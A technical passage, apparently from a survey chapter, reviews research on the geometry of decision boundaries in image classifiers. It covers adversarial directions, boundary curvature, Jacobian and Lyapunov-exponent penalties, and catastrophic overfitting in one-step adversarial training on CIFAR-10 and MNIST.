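Another attack on the same 9 could have changed it in a different direction, and the FTLE along the path from the 9 to the 4 does not show how close the decision boundary is in that direction. How representative a single path is depends on the shape of the boundary around the image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that shape in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The networks had not been trained on these images, whereas the path from the 9 began at a training image.

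### Fifty ways out of one image

The search begins with the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It then looks for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. At each round it minimises

$$\frac{1}{\ell(x+\delta)} + c\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for the true class. The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second penalises length. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and a binary search sets the constant $c$. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the true boundary may be somewhat closer than the search reports. Paiton and colleagues stopped after 50 directions, out of a possible 3,072, because of the computing cost.

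They also tabulate a network's accuracy when an attacker may use only the first direction, or only the second, up to a given length. Dividing this by the accuracy on clean images and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of correctly classified images whose label changes within that length. At each length in the following table, nearly every image has already crossed a boundary in the first direction.

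| ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, or MNIST network | Length | 1st direction (%) | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 2 | 97 | 94 | 88 | 85 | 81 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2 | 98 | 81 | 51 | 15 | 5 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 4 | 99 | 90 | 72 | 33 | 19 |

On CIFAR-10, the decision boundary is nearly as close along the tenth direction as along the first. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The distance to the boundary keeps growing slowly after the tenth direction, and for the normally trained network, the perturbations needed to cross it become visible only beyond the fiftieth.

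On MNIST, the decision boundary is comparably close in only two or three directions. This is very different from CIFAR-10, although Paiton and colleagues call the two sets of results largely consistent. For more than 95% of the 500 digits they tested, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Part of the reason is probably that most pixels of a digit are black, so a perturbation can only brighten them. Two perturbations that only brighten pixels are at right angles only if they brighten different ones. Whatever the cause, there are probably fewer similarly short adversarial paths from a handwritten digit than from a photograph.

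The ten close directions on CIFAR-10 can't all lead to the same flat piece of boundary. Suppose a flat boundary is $d$ away, and directions at right angles to one another reach it after $d_1, d_2, \dots$ units. Each ratio $d/d_k$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the perpendicular, and the squares of such cosines add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_k \frac{d^2}{d_k^2} \le 1$$

If ten directions reach a flat boundary within 0.25, the boundary is therefore at most $0.25/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.08, from the image. In the normally trained network, the distance to the boundary along the tenth direction was within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images, but the distance along the first was more than 0.1 for 54 of them. Both were true of at least 43 images. For these, a single flat boundary would have been at least 20% closer than any boundary point the search found. Since a flat boundary is the easiest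 kind to find, the boundary either bends around these images or consists of several pieces at similar distances.

The boundary around an image plausibly has several pieces, because different directions from the image can lead to different classes. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety as the entropy of the classes found in the first 50 directions. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and lowered it for birds and ships. Two directions may therefore reach the boundary at the same distance but lead to different classes, and sensitivity may differ between paths to different classes.

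### Mixing the directions

The boundary can be close along each of the 50 axes but farther away in directions between them. To check those directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace, giving every axis a Gaussian weight, and located the boundary along each direction by binary search. As they added axes, the typical distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. One hundred directions seem to be enough to estimate this distance. When they repeated the draw ten times in the 50-dimensional subspace of one image, the mean distance was 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 between draws.

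The boundary is probably close across a broad cone of directions around the attacks. They conclude that it is close throughout a large, continuous subspace, which would contradict the old idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. This is somewhat too strong, because they counted only the directions in which the boundary lay within the legal pixel range. These made up at least 40% of the sample for the normally trained network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one, so in some subspaces the averages may leave out more than half the directions. Gaussian weights are negative as often as positive, and a negative weight moves the image away from the boundary that the axis was chosen to reach. If there were a single flat boundary, half of all directions would never meet it. On MNIST, the boundary was outside the legal range for 90% of the random directions even in six-dimensional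 subspaces.

The subspace also has to come from an attack. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted projected gradient descent to randomly chosen subspaces, and found that its success depended on perturbation size and subspace dimension much as in a linear model. In such a model, projecting the gradient onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space leaves only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of its length, so the boundary is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far away in Euclidean distance within that subspace, or nearly eight times as far for 50 of 3,072 dimensions.

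*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a geometric reason why there are many adversarial directions. If the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, many directions lead off the manifold, and any of them may lead to a boundary. An attack on a photograph uses one of many adversarial directions, but together these directions are still a small part of the input space.

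### Curved and flat boundaries

The boundary that an attack reaches could differ in shape from the one between two natural images. Paiton and colleagues compared the two by their principal curvatures. Slicing a surface at some point with a plane that contains the perpendicular to the surface and a given direction along it produces a curve. The surface's curvature in that direction is $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point, so a tight bend has a high curvature and a flat surface has none. A cylinder of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 around its circumference and 0 along its length, and these two extremes are its principal curvatures. A decision boundary among CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures, each in a direction at right angles to the others.

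For a boundary between classes $a$ and $b$, let $F = z_a - z_b$ be the difference between their logits and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction $v$ of length one along the boundary, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}$$

as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) put it in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, because they are piecewise linear. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELU, a smooth activation function, and measured the curvature for 50 images and ten adversarial directions per image.

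The mean curvature was larger at boundaries between an image and its adversarial version than at boundaries between two test images. The boundary was also more curved within the subspaces the attack found than within random subspaces. In the normally trained network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, which in the paper's convention means the boundary bends away from the image. The image's own class then takes up more than half of the immediate surroundings, as Bell and colleagues had inferred from the persistence of the goldfinch.

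Adversarial training made both kinds of boundary flatter. This agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), who reported in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Paiton and colleagues measured less flattening in random subspaces than in adversarial ones.

Fawzi and colleagues found in 2018 that the decision boundary is nearly flat in most directions. They examined two small networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points closest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. The boundary curved strongly in only a few directions, which were largely the same across images. They also collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and found that the boundary was strongly curved in those directions near images the network had not seen. This is a rare direct test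 of whether a local geometric property measured at training images also holds around new images from the same distribution.

The 200 most strongly shared directions also help explain why the two kinds of path meet different boundaries. A random perturbation has about 6% of its squared length in these directions, as expected for 200 out of 3,072. Adversarial perturbations had 41% in LeNet and 36% in NiN, while the difference between two natural images had only about 1%. So a path from one photograph to another hardly moves in the directions where the boundary curves. Bell and colleagues found that the two kinds of path also cross the boundary at different angles.

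Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas, including the one behind these results, are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be $1/r$. For a radius of 0.1, one older formula had an average error of 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. But these errors equal 10 divided by the number of dimensions, which is what would result if the formula got every curvature along the surface right and added a zero for the perpendicular direction. With 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero makes no practical difference. A second formula had smaller errors at this radius but far larger ones at radii of 1 and 10. The reason may be that, as printed, it projects onto the surface without first scaling the gradient to length one. Fawzi and colleagues print the projection the same way, so their numbers are reliable only if their program did the scaling.

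### Training method and architecture

According to Paiton and colleagues, training method affects the distance and curvature of the boundary far more than architecture or test accuracy. Adversarial training moved ResNet-50's nearest boundary up to about eight times as far away, although it lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network, had nearly the same distances as ResNet-50 after ordinary training and greater distances after adversarial training, but the gap between the two networks was still small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

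This is good evidence about training but weaker evidence about architecture. Both CIFAR-10 networks are residual convolutional networks, and the researchers trained only one copy of each. On MNIST, they trained five copies, which differed less from one another than individual images did. None of these networks resembles the network of 16 narrow tanh layers in which Storm and colleagues observed the FTLE rise and fall, and depth and width strongly affected sensitivity in that design.

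### From the boundary back to sensitivity

Distances and curvatures describe where the boundary is, but classifiers with the same boundary can have very different sensitivities. Multiplying all logits by ten makes them ten times as sensitive but does not change any label, so every distance and curvature stays the same. In the circle problem, a less artificial example, the narrow networks had a sensitivity ridge and the wide ones did not, though all of them had learned roughly the same circle.

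The logit margin's average slope along a path to the decision boundary equals the margin at the image divided by the distance to the boundary. All 50 paths start from the same image, and so the same margin, which makes their average slopes inversely proportional to their distances. In the normally trained ResNet-50, the nearest boundary was typically a little over 0.1 away in the first direction and between 0.1 and 0.25 away in the tenth. The average slope along the tenth path is therefore typically at least about 40% of the slope along the first. In this limited sense, one path represents the sensitivity along the others, but paths with equal average slopes can still be steepest at different points.

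To find out whether the slope peaks at the boundary, one needs a second derivative that the curvature leaves out. Let $n$ be the direction of the gradient $\nabla F$ at a boundary point. As the input moves along $n$, the size of the gradient changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\big\|\nabla F(x + s\,n)\big\|_2 = n^\top H\, n$$

This rate is zero if the sensitivity of the logit difference peaks exactly at the boundary. Principal curvatures use $H$ only in directions along the boundary, so they do not depend on $n^\top H n$. But computing them requires the gradient and the second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues could have reported $\|\nabla F\|$ and $n^\top H n$ at their boundary points with little extra work. Comparing $\|\nabla F\|$ there with its value at the clean image would show, for 500 paths per network, whether sensitivity rises towards the boundary. The FTLE at the last hidden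 layer would still have to be measured separately.

An older method shows the slope itself, but only as a picture. Yu and colleagues plotted the logit margin over a plane through a test image and called the result the decision surface. Its zero contour is the decision boundary. They drew one plane for a random direction and three for attack directions, which they computed from an untargeted loss, a loss targeted at the least likely class, and the Carlini–Wagner loss. The contour lines were very dense along all three attack directions, which indicates a steep margin. Attacks with different objectives thus seem to exploit the same steepness, further evidence that a single attack can represent others. But they computed each direction from the gradient at the starting image, so the plots show straight lines rather than the route an iterative attack would take.

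Yu and colleagues also expand the margin to second order:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the margin at the image. They propose the average size of the entries of $\nabla m$ and of the eigenvalues of $H$ as an indicator of robustness. The second-order term can describe the earlier example in which the margin starts at 3 and its slope climbs from 1 to 3 over 1.5 units. But it makes the slope change at a constant rate along any straight line, so it can't describe a slope that rises to a peak and then falls. Describing such a slope also requires measurements away from the image.

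### Regions on the far side

An adversarial path ends in a region that the network assigns to another class. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether such a region is connected to the natural images of that class. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, put in the same class. If the straight line between two images left the class, an algorithm moved the line's midpoint to the nearest point in the class, then repeated the process on each half. In one set of 1,000 pairs, both images were natural. In another, one image was adversarial, and in a third, one was perturbed noise.

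The algorithm found a connecting path for every pair. On average, the paths were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. If all the extra length came from a single detour at the midpoint, the path would stray from the straight line by 0.7% of the distance between the images. The researchers checked points at intervals of about a ten-thousandth of that distance, so gaps are unlikely but possible.

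If the digit network behaves the same way, the perturbed 9 belongs to the same connected region as the real 4s. That would fit the low FTLE at the end of the path, but connected regions can still be thin. In three other ImageNet networks (ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19), about one in five random blends of two images from a class fell outside that class, and the share grew quickly with the number of images blended. The low persistence of many adversarial images therefore doesn't rule out a connected region.

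### The volume of the boundary and vanishing gradients

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure how much boundary a region contains rather than how far away it is. The boundary's volume is its surface area, generalised to many dimensions. A thin layer extending $\varepsilon$ to each side of a surface has a volume of about $2\varepsilon$ times the surface's area. Burfitt and colleagues therefore draw 100,000 random points, apply the fast gradient sign method to each with a tiny $\varepsilon$, and calculate the share whose labels change. This share is proportional to the amount of boundary in the region, provided that the attack works.

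They sampled boxes around training images and around boundary points on lines between images of different classes. They then varied dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The amount around the boundary points tended to increase with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too general, but the results suggest that a network can have a simple boundary near its training images and a more complicated one between the classes.

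While testing the method, they ran into a problem that also affects adversarial paths. In networks trained well past the point of lowest test loss, the loss gradient became tiny far from the boundary, and the computer often returned exactly zero. They attribute this to the network's output having largely converged there. For two classes, the cause is again the factor $1-p$ in the loss gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the current class. If the logits differ by 20, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, however steep the logits are.

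The sign method ignores the size of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step. But if the gradient is exactly zero at the starting image, the path never leaves that image, even though the boundary may still be close. Keeping only successful attacks also distorts averages over many paths, because it excludes the images that the network classified most confidently, and sensitivity may well follow a different profile around those.

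A targeted attack has this problem at the end of its path instead of the start. An attack that turns a 9 into a 4 lowers the loss for class 4, and with only these two classes, the logit gradients are multiplied by $1-p_4$. This factor is close to 1 at a clean 9, so the attack starts normally. The gradient vanishes only once $p_4$ is close to 1, and the path may then stop before it gets much further into the class 4 region. The softmax causes the problem in both cases, so the vanishing gradient does not show that the last hidden layer is insensitive there. Attacking the logit margin directly avoids the problem unless the hidden layers themselves have saturated.

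## Training that changes sensitivity along the path

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained without any attempt to control their sensitivity. Changing sensitivity deliberately tests its relation to robustness better than comparing networks that also differ in many other ways. Researchers either penalize sensitivity in the training loss or train on perturbed images so that the network classifies correctly further along the path. Both methods modify the network's behaviour at selected points and rely on the effect extending to nearby points. In the kind of adversarial training that needs the least compute, the effect sometimes does not extend to those points at all.

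### A penalty on the Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes train a network normally and then continue the training with an extra term in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \|J(x_i)\|_F^2}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, the sums run over the training images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the Frobenius norm, so it covers every direction an attack could take. Each training step needs one more backward pass to differentiate the Jacobian with respect to the weights.

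The test used a small convolutional network on MNIST with $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column gives the length of the perturbation DeepFool needed to change the label, as a percentage of the image's length, averaged over images.

| Training | Jacobian norm, original images | Jacobian norm, perturbed images | Test accuracy (%) | Perturbation needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.14 | 0.188 | 99.08 | 20.7 |
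| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 99.03 | 22.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 98.44 | 34.2 |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 98.00 | 36.3 |

The penalty applied only at the original images, but it also lowered sensitivity at the perturbed ones, where the norm fell by a factor of 3.4. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried applying the penalty at perturbed images, or at points where the norm was largest, and found that applying it at the original images worked best.

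The penalty, though, increased the rise in sensitivity along the path from about a third to 75%. The two norm columns give sensitivity at the start of the path and at the point where DeepFool stops, which is about at the decision boundary. Adversarial training almost removed the rise and left sensitivity at the original images unchanged, but the boundary hardly moved.

The drop in sensitivity is also larger than the gain in robustness. Shrinking all the logits lowers the norm without changing any label, and cross-entropy does not entirely prevent this. In the table, the norm at the original images fell by a factor of 4.4, but the perturbation needed to change the label grew by a factor of only 1.7. The distance to the boundary equals the logit margin divided by the average slope, so the margins probably shrank to less than half their former size.

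On CIFAR-10 the required perturbation rose from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's length, with no loss of accuracy. It rose to 6.03% when the penalty was combined with adversarial training. Stronger penalties eventually stopped helping. On MNIST, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered test accuracy to 95.24% and slightly reduced the distance to the boundary.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried the penalty at earlier layers, including the last hidden layer, where the digit experiment measured the FTLE. With the penalty at that layer, the required perturbation on MNIST fell from 34.2% to 28.2%. With the penalty one layer earlier, it was 23.2%, not much better than with no defence. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty does not cover, make up for the lost sensitivity.

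### Suppressing the ridge in a neural ODE

In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise the FTLE itself. Their networks are neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), in which an input $x(0)$ moves continuously according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(\theta(t), x(t))$$

until a final time $T$. The weights $\theta(t)$ may change along the way, and a final affine layer turns the end position into a prediction. In practice, a computer follows the motion in small steps and at each one adds $f$ times the step length to the current position. With steps of length 1, the result is a residual network. Time takes the place of depth, so the FTLE is a rate per unit of time instead of per layer.

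The penalty is the average over the training points of

$$\max\{\lambda_1([0, T_1], x),\ \delta\}$$

multiplied by a strength $\gamma$, where $\lambda_1([0, T_1], x)$ is the FTLE from the start up to time $T_1$. Where the exponent is below the threshold $\delta$, the penalty is constant and has no effect on the weights. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $T_1 = 2$, for example, the flow can stretch tiny changes by up to $e^{0.1}$, or about 10%, at no extra cost.

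Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised only the early part of the motion because the exponents were largest over short intervals and because most of the straightening of the curved border between the classes happened early. Stopping early also reduces the computation needed for the penalty, which grows with the square of $T_1$, so stopping at $T_1 = 2$ instead of 10 takes a twenty-fifth as much.

They tried this on 4,000 points of the two-moons problem, with two networks that ran until $T = 10$. One had the same weights throughout, and the other switched between five sets of weights. They trained each with and without the penalty, from identical initial weights.

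In the first network, penalising the whole interval lowered the exponents almost equally everywhere but barely changed the predictions, because the final layer, which the penalty does not cover, compensated for the weaker flow. The later layers in Jakubovitz and Giryes's networks may have compensated in the same way.

Penalising only the early motion had a clearer effect. The ridge near the centre of the plane disappeared in the first network, with $T_1 = 2$, and blurred in the second, with $T_1 = 6$. The strip where both classes had a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 widened, but the networks still separated the classes.

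Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude from plots that the penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they report no attacks. They describe the low-confidence strip as the decision boundary with a tolerance, but a wider strip does not mean the boundary is further from the data. In the two-class example with logit $2x_1$, the strip where the predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.41 units wide. Halving the logit widens the strip to 0.81 units, but an attack on an input 1.5 units from the boundary still has to move it 1.5 units. Halving the logit does lower the network's confidence just beyond the boundary, so a system that rejects uncertain predictions would catch more of the attacks that stop there, though an attacker could respond by moving the input further.

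These tests therefore do not settle Storm and colleagues' conjecture that networks are harder to attack when they rely less on ridges. The Jacobian penalty results support a different claim, that lower sensitivity at the logits is associated with a more distant boundary.

### Locating the boundary without a ridge

Where the ridge disappeared from the FTLE map of the first neural ODE, the network still had a decision boundary. This is possible because the final layer can supply the steepness that the flow lacks. If two neighbouring points of opposite classes are 0.4 apart and the output has to change by 2 between them, its average slope must be at least 5. If the final layer multiplies by 10, the flow needs a slope of only 0.5, which over a time of 10 corresponds to a negative exponent at the boundary, about $-0.07$.

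Even without the penalty, the ridge and the boundary did not coincide exactly, and Kuehn and Wöhrer attribute this difference to the final layer as well. Panahi and colleagues' geometry-aware fine-tuning had the opposite aim, and gave the hidden layers a cleaner ridge while keeping the boundary in place. So training can add or remove a ridge without changing the labels much. Any correlation between the FTLE and the boundary is specific to a trained network, and anyone using it has to check it again after changing the training method. The logit margin is safer because it is zero on the boundary whatever the sensitivity.

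### Training on the end point of one step

Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at perturbed images. Training with $N$ steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image takes roughly $N$ times as long as usual, which is a strong incentive to use the one-step fast gradient sign method.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that one-step training can work almost as well as multi-step training. But sometimes the network's accuracy under an iterated attack drops to 0% within a couple of epochs, while it still resists the one-step attack. The paper named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The last column is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

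| Training attack starts from | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| A random point in the allowed region | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| A random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| A random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

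The collapse happens on the training images as well as on new ones, although the name may suggest that it affects only new ones. The network fails on perturbations that the training attack did not produce. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a collapsed network, the attack's pixel changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas against a robust network they tended to lie near the limit.

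### Right at both ends and wrong in between

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the fraction of the full one-step perturbation, so that $t = 0$ is the clean image and $t = 1$ is the image used for training. Suppose the logit margin along this line is

$$m(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2$$

| $t$ | Margin | Slope of the margin | Margin predicted from the initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 1 |
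| 0.25 | −0.125 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | 3 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | −5 |

At the clean image, the margin falls at a rate of 6, so the linear estimate of the margin at the end of the step is $-5$, which would be a confident misclassification. The actual margin there is 1, the same as for the clean image. But the network misclassifies every point from $t = 0.21$ to $t = 0.79$, so a one-step attack using half the allowed perturbation would succeed even though the full step fails.

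A network can resist the one-step attack at 8/255 and still misclassify images at smaller perturbations along the same line. Robustness up to 8/255 would rule this out, because it covers every perturbation within that limit, including all those within 4/255. Resisting the one-step attack is a much weaker property, since it concerns only one point for each image, at the far end of the line. The loss at that point contains no information about the points before it, and training never evaluates the network at those points, so it doesn't penalize mistakes there.

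The sensitivity profile here is also very different from the one on the path from the 9 to the 4. The slope is steepest at the two correctly classified ends, falls to about 3.5 where the label changes, and is zero in the middle of the misclassified stretch.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) links the collapse to one-step training's use of only maximum-size perturbations, which distorts the decision boundary. In the networks it describes, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% and accuracy under the one-step attack rises to 100%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots a similarly distorted boundary for a network after one-step training. The network misclassifies inputs over some ranges of perturbation size below the maximum.

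*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) checks this by stopping the one-step perturbation at 20%, 60% or 100% of its length. Shorter perturbations cause fewer misclassifications than longer ones in a robust network, but more after the collapse. The paper suggests that the network may have formed a new boundary around the perturbed training points, in which case the line would cross a boundary twice, as in the example.

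### Gradients that change direction

The one-step attack finds the worst perturbation in the allowed region if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore measure how much the gradient's direction changes. Their gradient alignment is the average of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y),\ \nabla_x \ell(x + \eta, y)\big)$$

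where $\eta$ is random noise within the allowed region. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are typically at right angles.

One study trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within an epoch, gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the loss reached by PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss reached by the one-step attack, so the single step had been a good substitute for PGD. Because the nearby point is chosen at random and not by an attack, the fall in alignment shows that the loss changed around the images in general, not only along the line of the attack.

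Andriushchenko and Flammarion dispute Wong and colleagues' proposal that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations, including ones that change a pixel by less than the limit. To test the proposal, they trained with ten-step PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the allowed region, so that each pixel changed by the maximum. The network was as robust as with ordinary PGD training (50.64% and 50.48%). This result also limits Kim and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that training only on maximum perturbations is not enough to cause a collapse if the attack takes several steps to find them.

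One explanation is that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average length is about that of a fixed change of 7/255 per pixel. The error of a linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the length, so the shortening reduces the error by about a quarter. If that is the whole benefit, a shorter step without randomness should work about as well. With early stopping, a plain step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. A random start also doesn't prevent training from failing at larger perturbation limits. It raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was 0%.

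Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

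Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the cosine to the training loss. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, this term does not depend on the size of the gradient. A linear classifier with a very steep slope has no GradAlign penalty, even though its boundary may be very close to the data. GradAlign makes the one-step attack accurate, and adversarial training then has to move the boundary. On CIFAR-10, they saw no collapse with GradAlign at any limit up to 16/255, or at 24/255 or 32/255. Training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step attack, which loses much of the time saved by taking one attack step instead of several.

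It is unclear how general the problem is. On ImageNet, plain one-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary there. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but training without one did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result.

### How misleading gradients make a network look robust

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed region, or because the gradient points the attack in the wrong direction. Counting failed attacks doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, after the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network withstood the one-step attack on 86.7% of the test images, twice as many as before, although it had lost all robustness to PGD.

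An attack with several steps can still miss misclassified points. In the example, an iterated attack that always takes the full step jumps from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, where the slope is reversed, and then jumps back. It never lands on a misclassified point, whereas an attack with steps of 0.25 succeeds at once. On real networks, an attack with small steps can also fail. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attacked collapsed CIFAR-10 networks with three steps of 2/255 each. Measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the same networks.

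Pan's explanation is that the logits saturate, which creates a flat region where short attacks stall but longer ones still reach the boundary. This is probably incomplete, since a sign-based attack takes full steps even where the gradient is tiny, so the gradient's signs must also give the attack a poor direction. Supporting this, the cosine between the training attack's direction and the one PGD found fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse.

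A small slope at the image can also make the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary far too large, as in the squared-error example with Gaussian classes. The Jacobian penalty lowers the slope at the images themselves, so it might only hide a boundary that is still close. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the penalty with DeepFool, the one-step attack and an attack that changes a few pixels strongly, but not with PGD. DeepFool recomputes the gradient at each step, and the Jacobian norms were lower where it stopped, which suggests that the improvement is real. But DeepFool can miss a closer boundary point, so the distances it finds are upper bounds on the true distances. PGD with many small steps and random restarts would be a more convincing test.

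### What sets off the collapse

Some images seem more likely to trigger catastrophic overfitting than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) groups the CIFAR-10 training images by the norm of their loss gradient and trains a separate network on each group. As the step size increases, catastrophic overfitting appears first in the networks trained on images with large gradients. High local sensitivity at the training images is therefore a warning sign. However, the groups may differ in other ways, since ambiguous images also tend to have large loss gradients.

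The data can also cause catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) induced it by making controlled changes to datasets of natural images. As the title indicates, the decisive factor was the kind of useful but non-robust feature that Ilyas and colleagues had studied.

Pan looked for the cause in the weights instead. He trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the plain one-step attack, and every 100 batches he saved the network and a running average of its recent weights. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. From one saved copy to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

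He then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, at 12 points in training before and after the collapse. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along these lines. After the collapse, however, the same movement removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, with the steepest drop 60% to 80% of the way along. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

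The worked example fits this account if one adds a parameter $a$ that depends on the weights:

$$m_a(t) = 1 - a\,t\,(1 - t)$$

The margin is 1 at both ends for every value of $a$, so a loss computed at the end point does not change as $a$ grows. The lowest margin on the line is $1 - a/4$, which becomes negative when $a$ exceeds 4. A slow drift from 0 to 6 would therefore have no visible effect on the labels for the first two thirds of the way, after which mistakes would suddenly appear in the middle of the line. (That this resembles Pan's 60% to 80% is a coincidence.)

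In the real network, about 16% of the initially robust validation images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image, and images with a small logit margin tended to lose it first. The alignment between the training attack and PGD also began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is too short a time to show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

A flat training loss explains why the network does not recover, but not why the weights start to drift in that direction. Pan's theoretical argument assumes a random drift with no preferred direction. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain one-step training, where the drift eventually moves the average too. However, he measured the drift in that same setting.

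His remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops too far. He checks this after every epoch with ten-step PGD on held-out images, because the one-step attack would not detect the collapse. Resetting the weights fails with plain one-step training because of the biased drift, but it works with a modified method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with this modified method collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The resulting networks reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.
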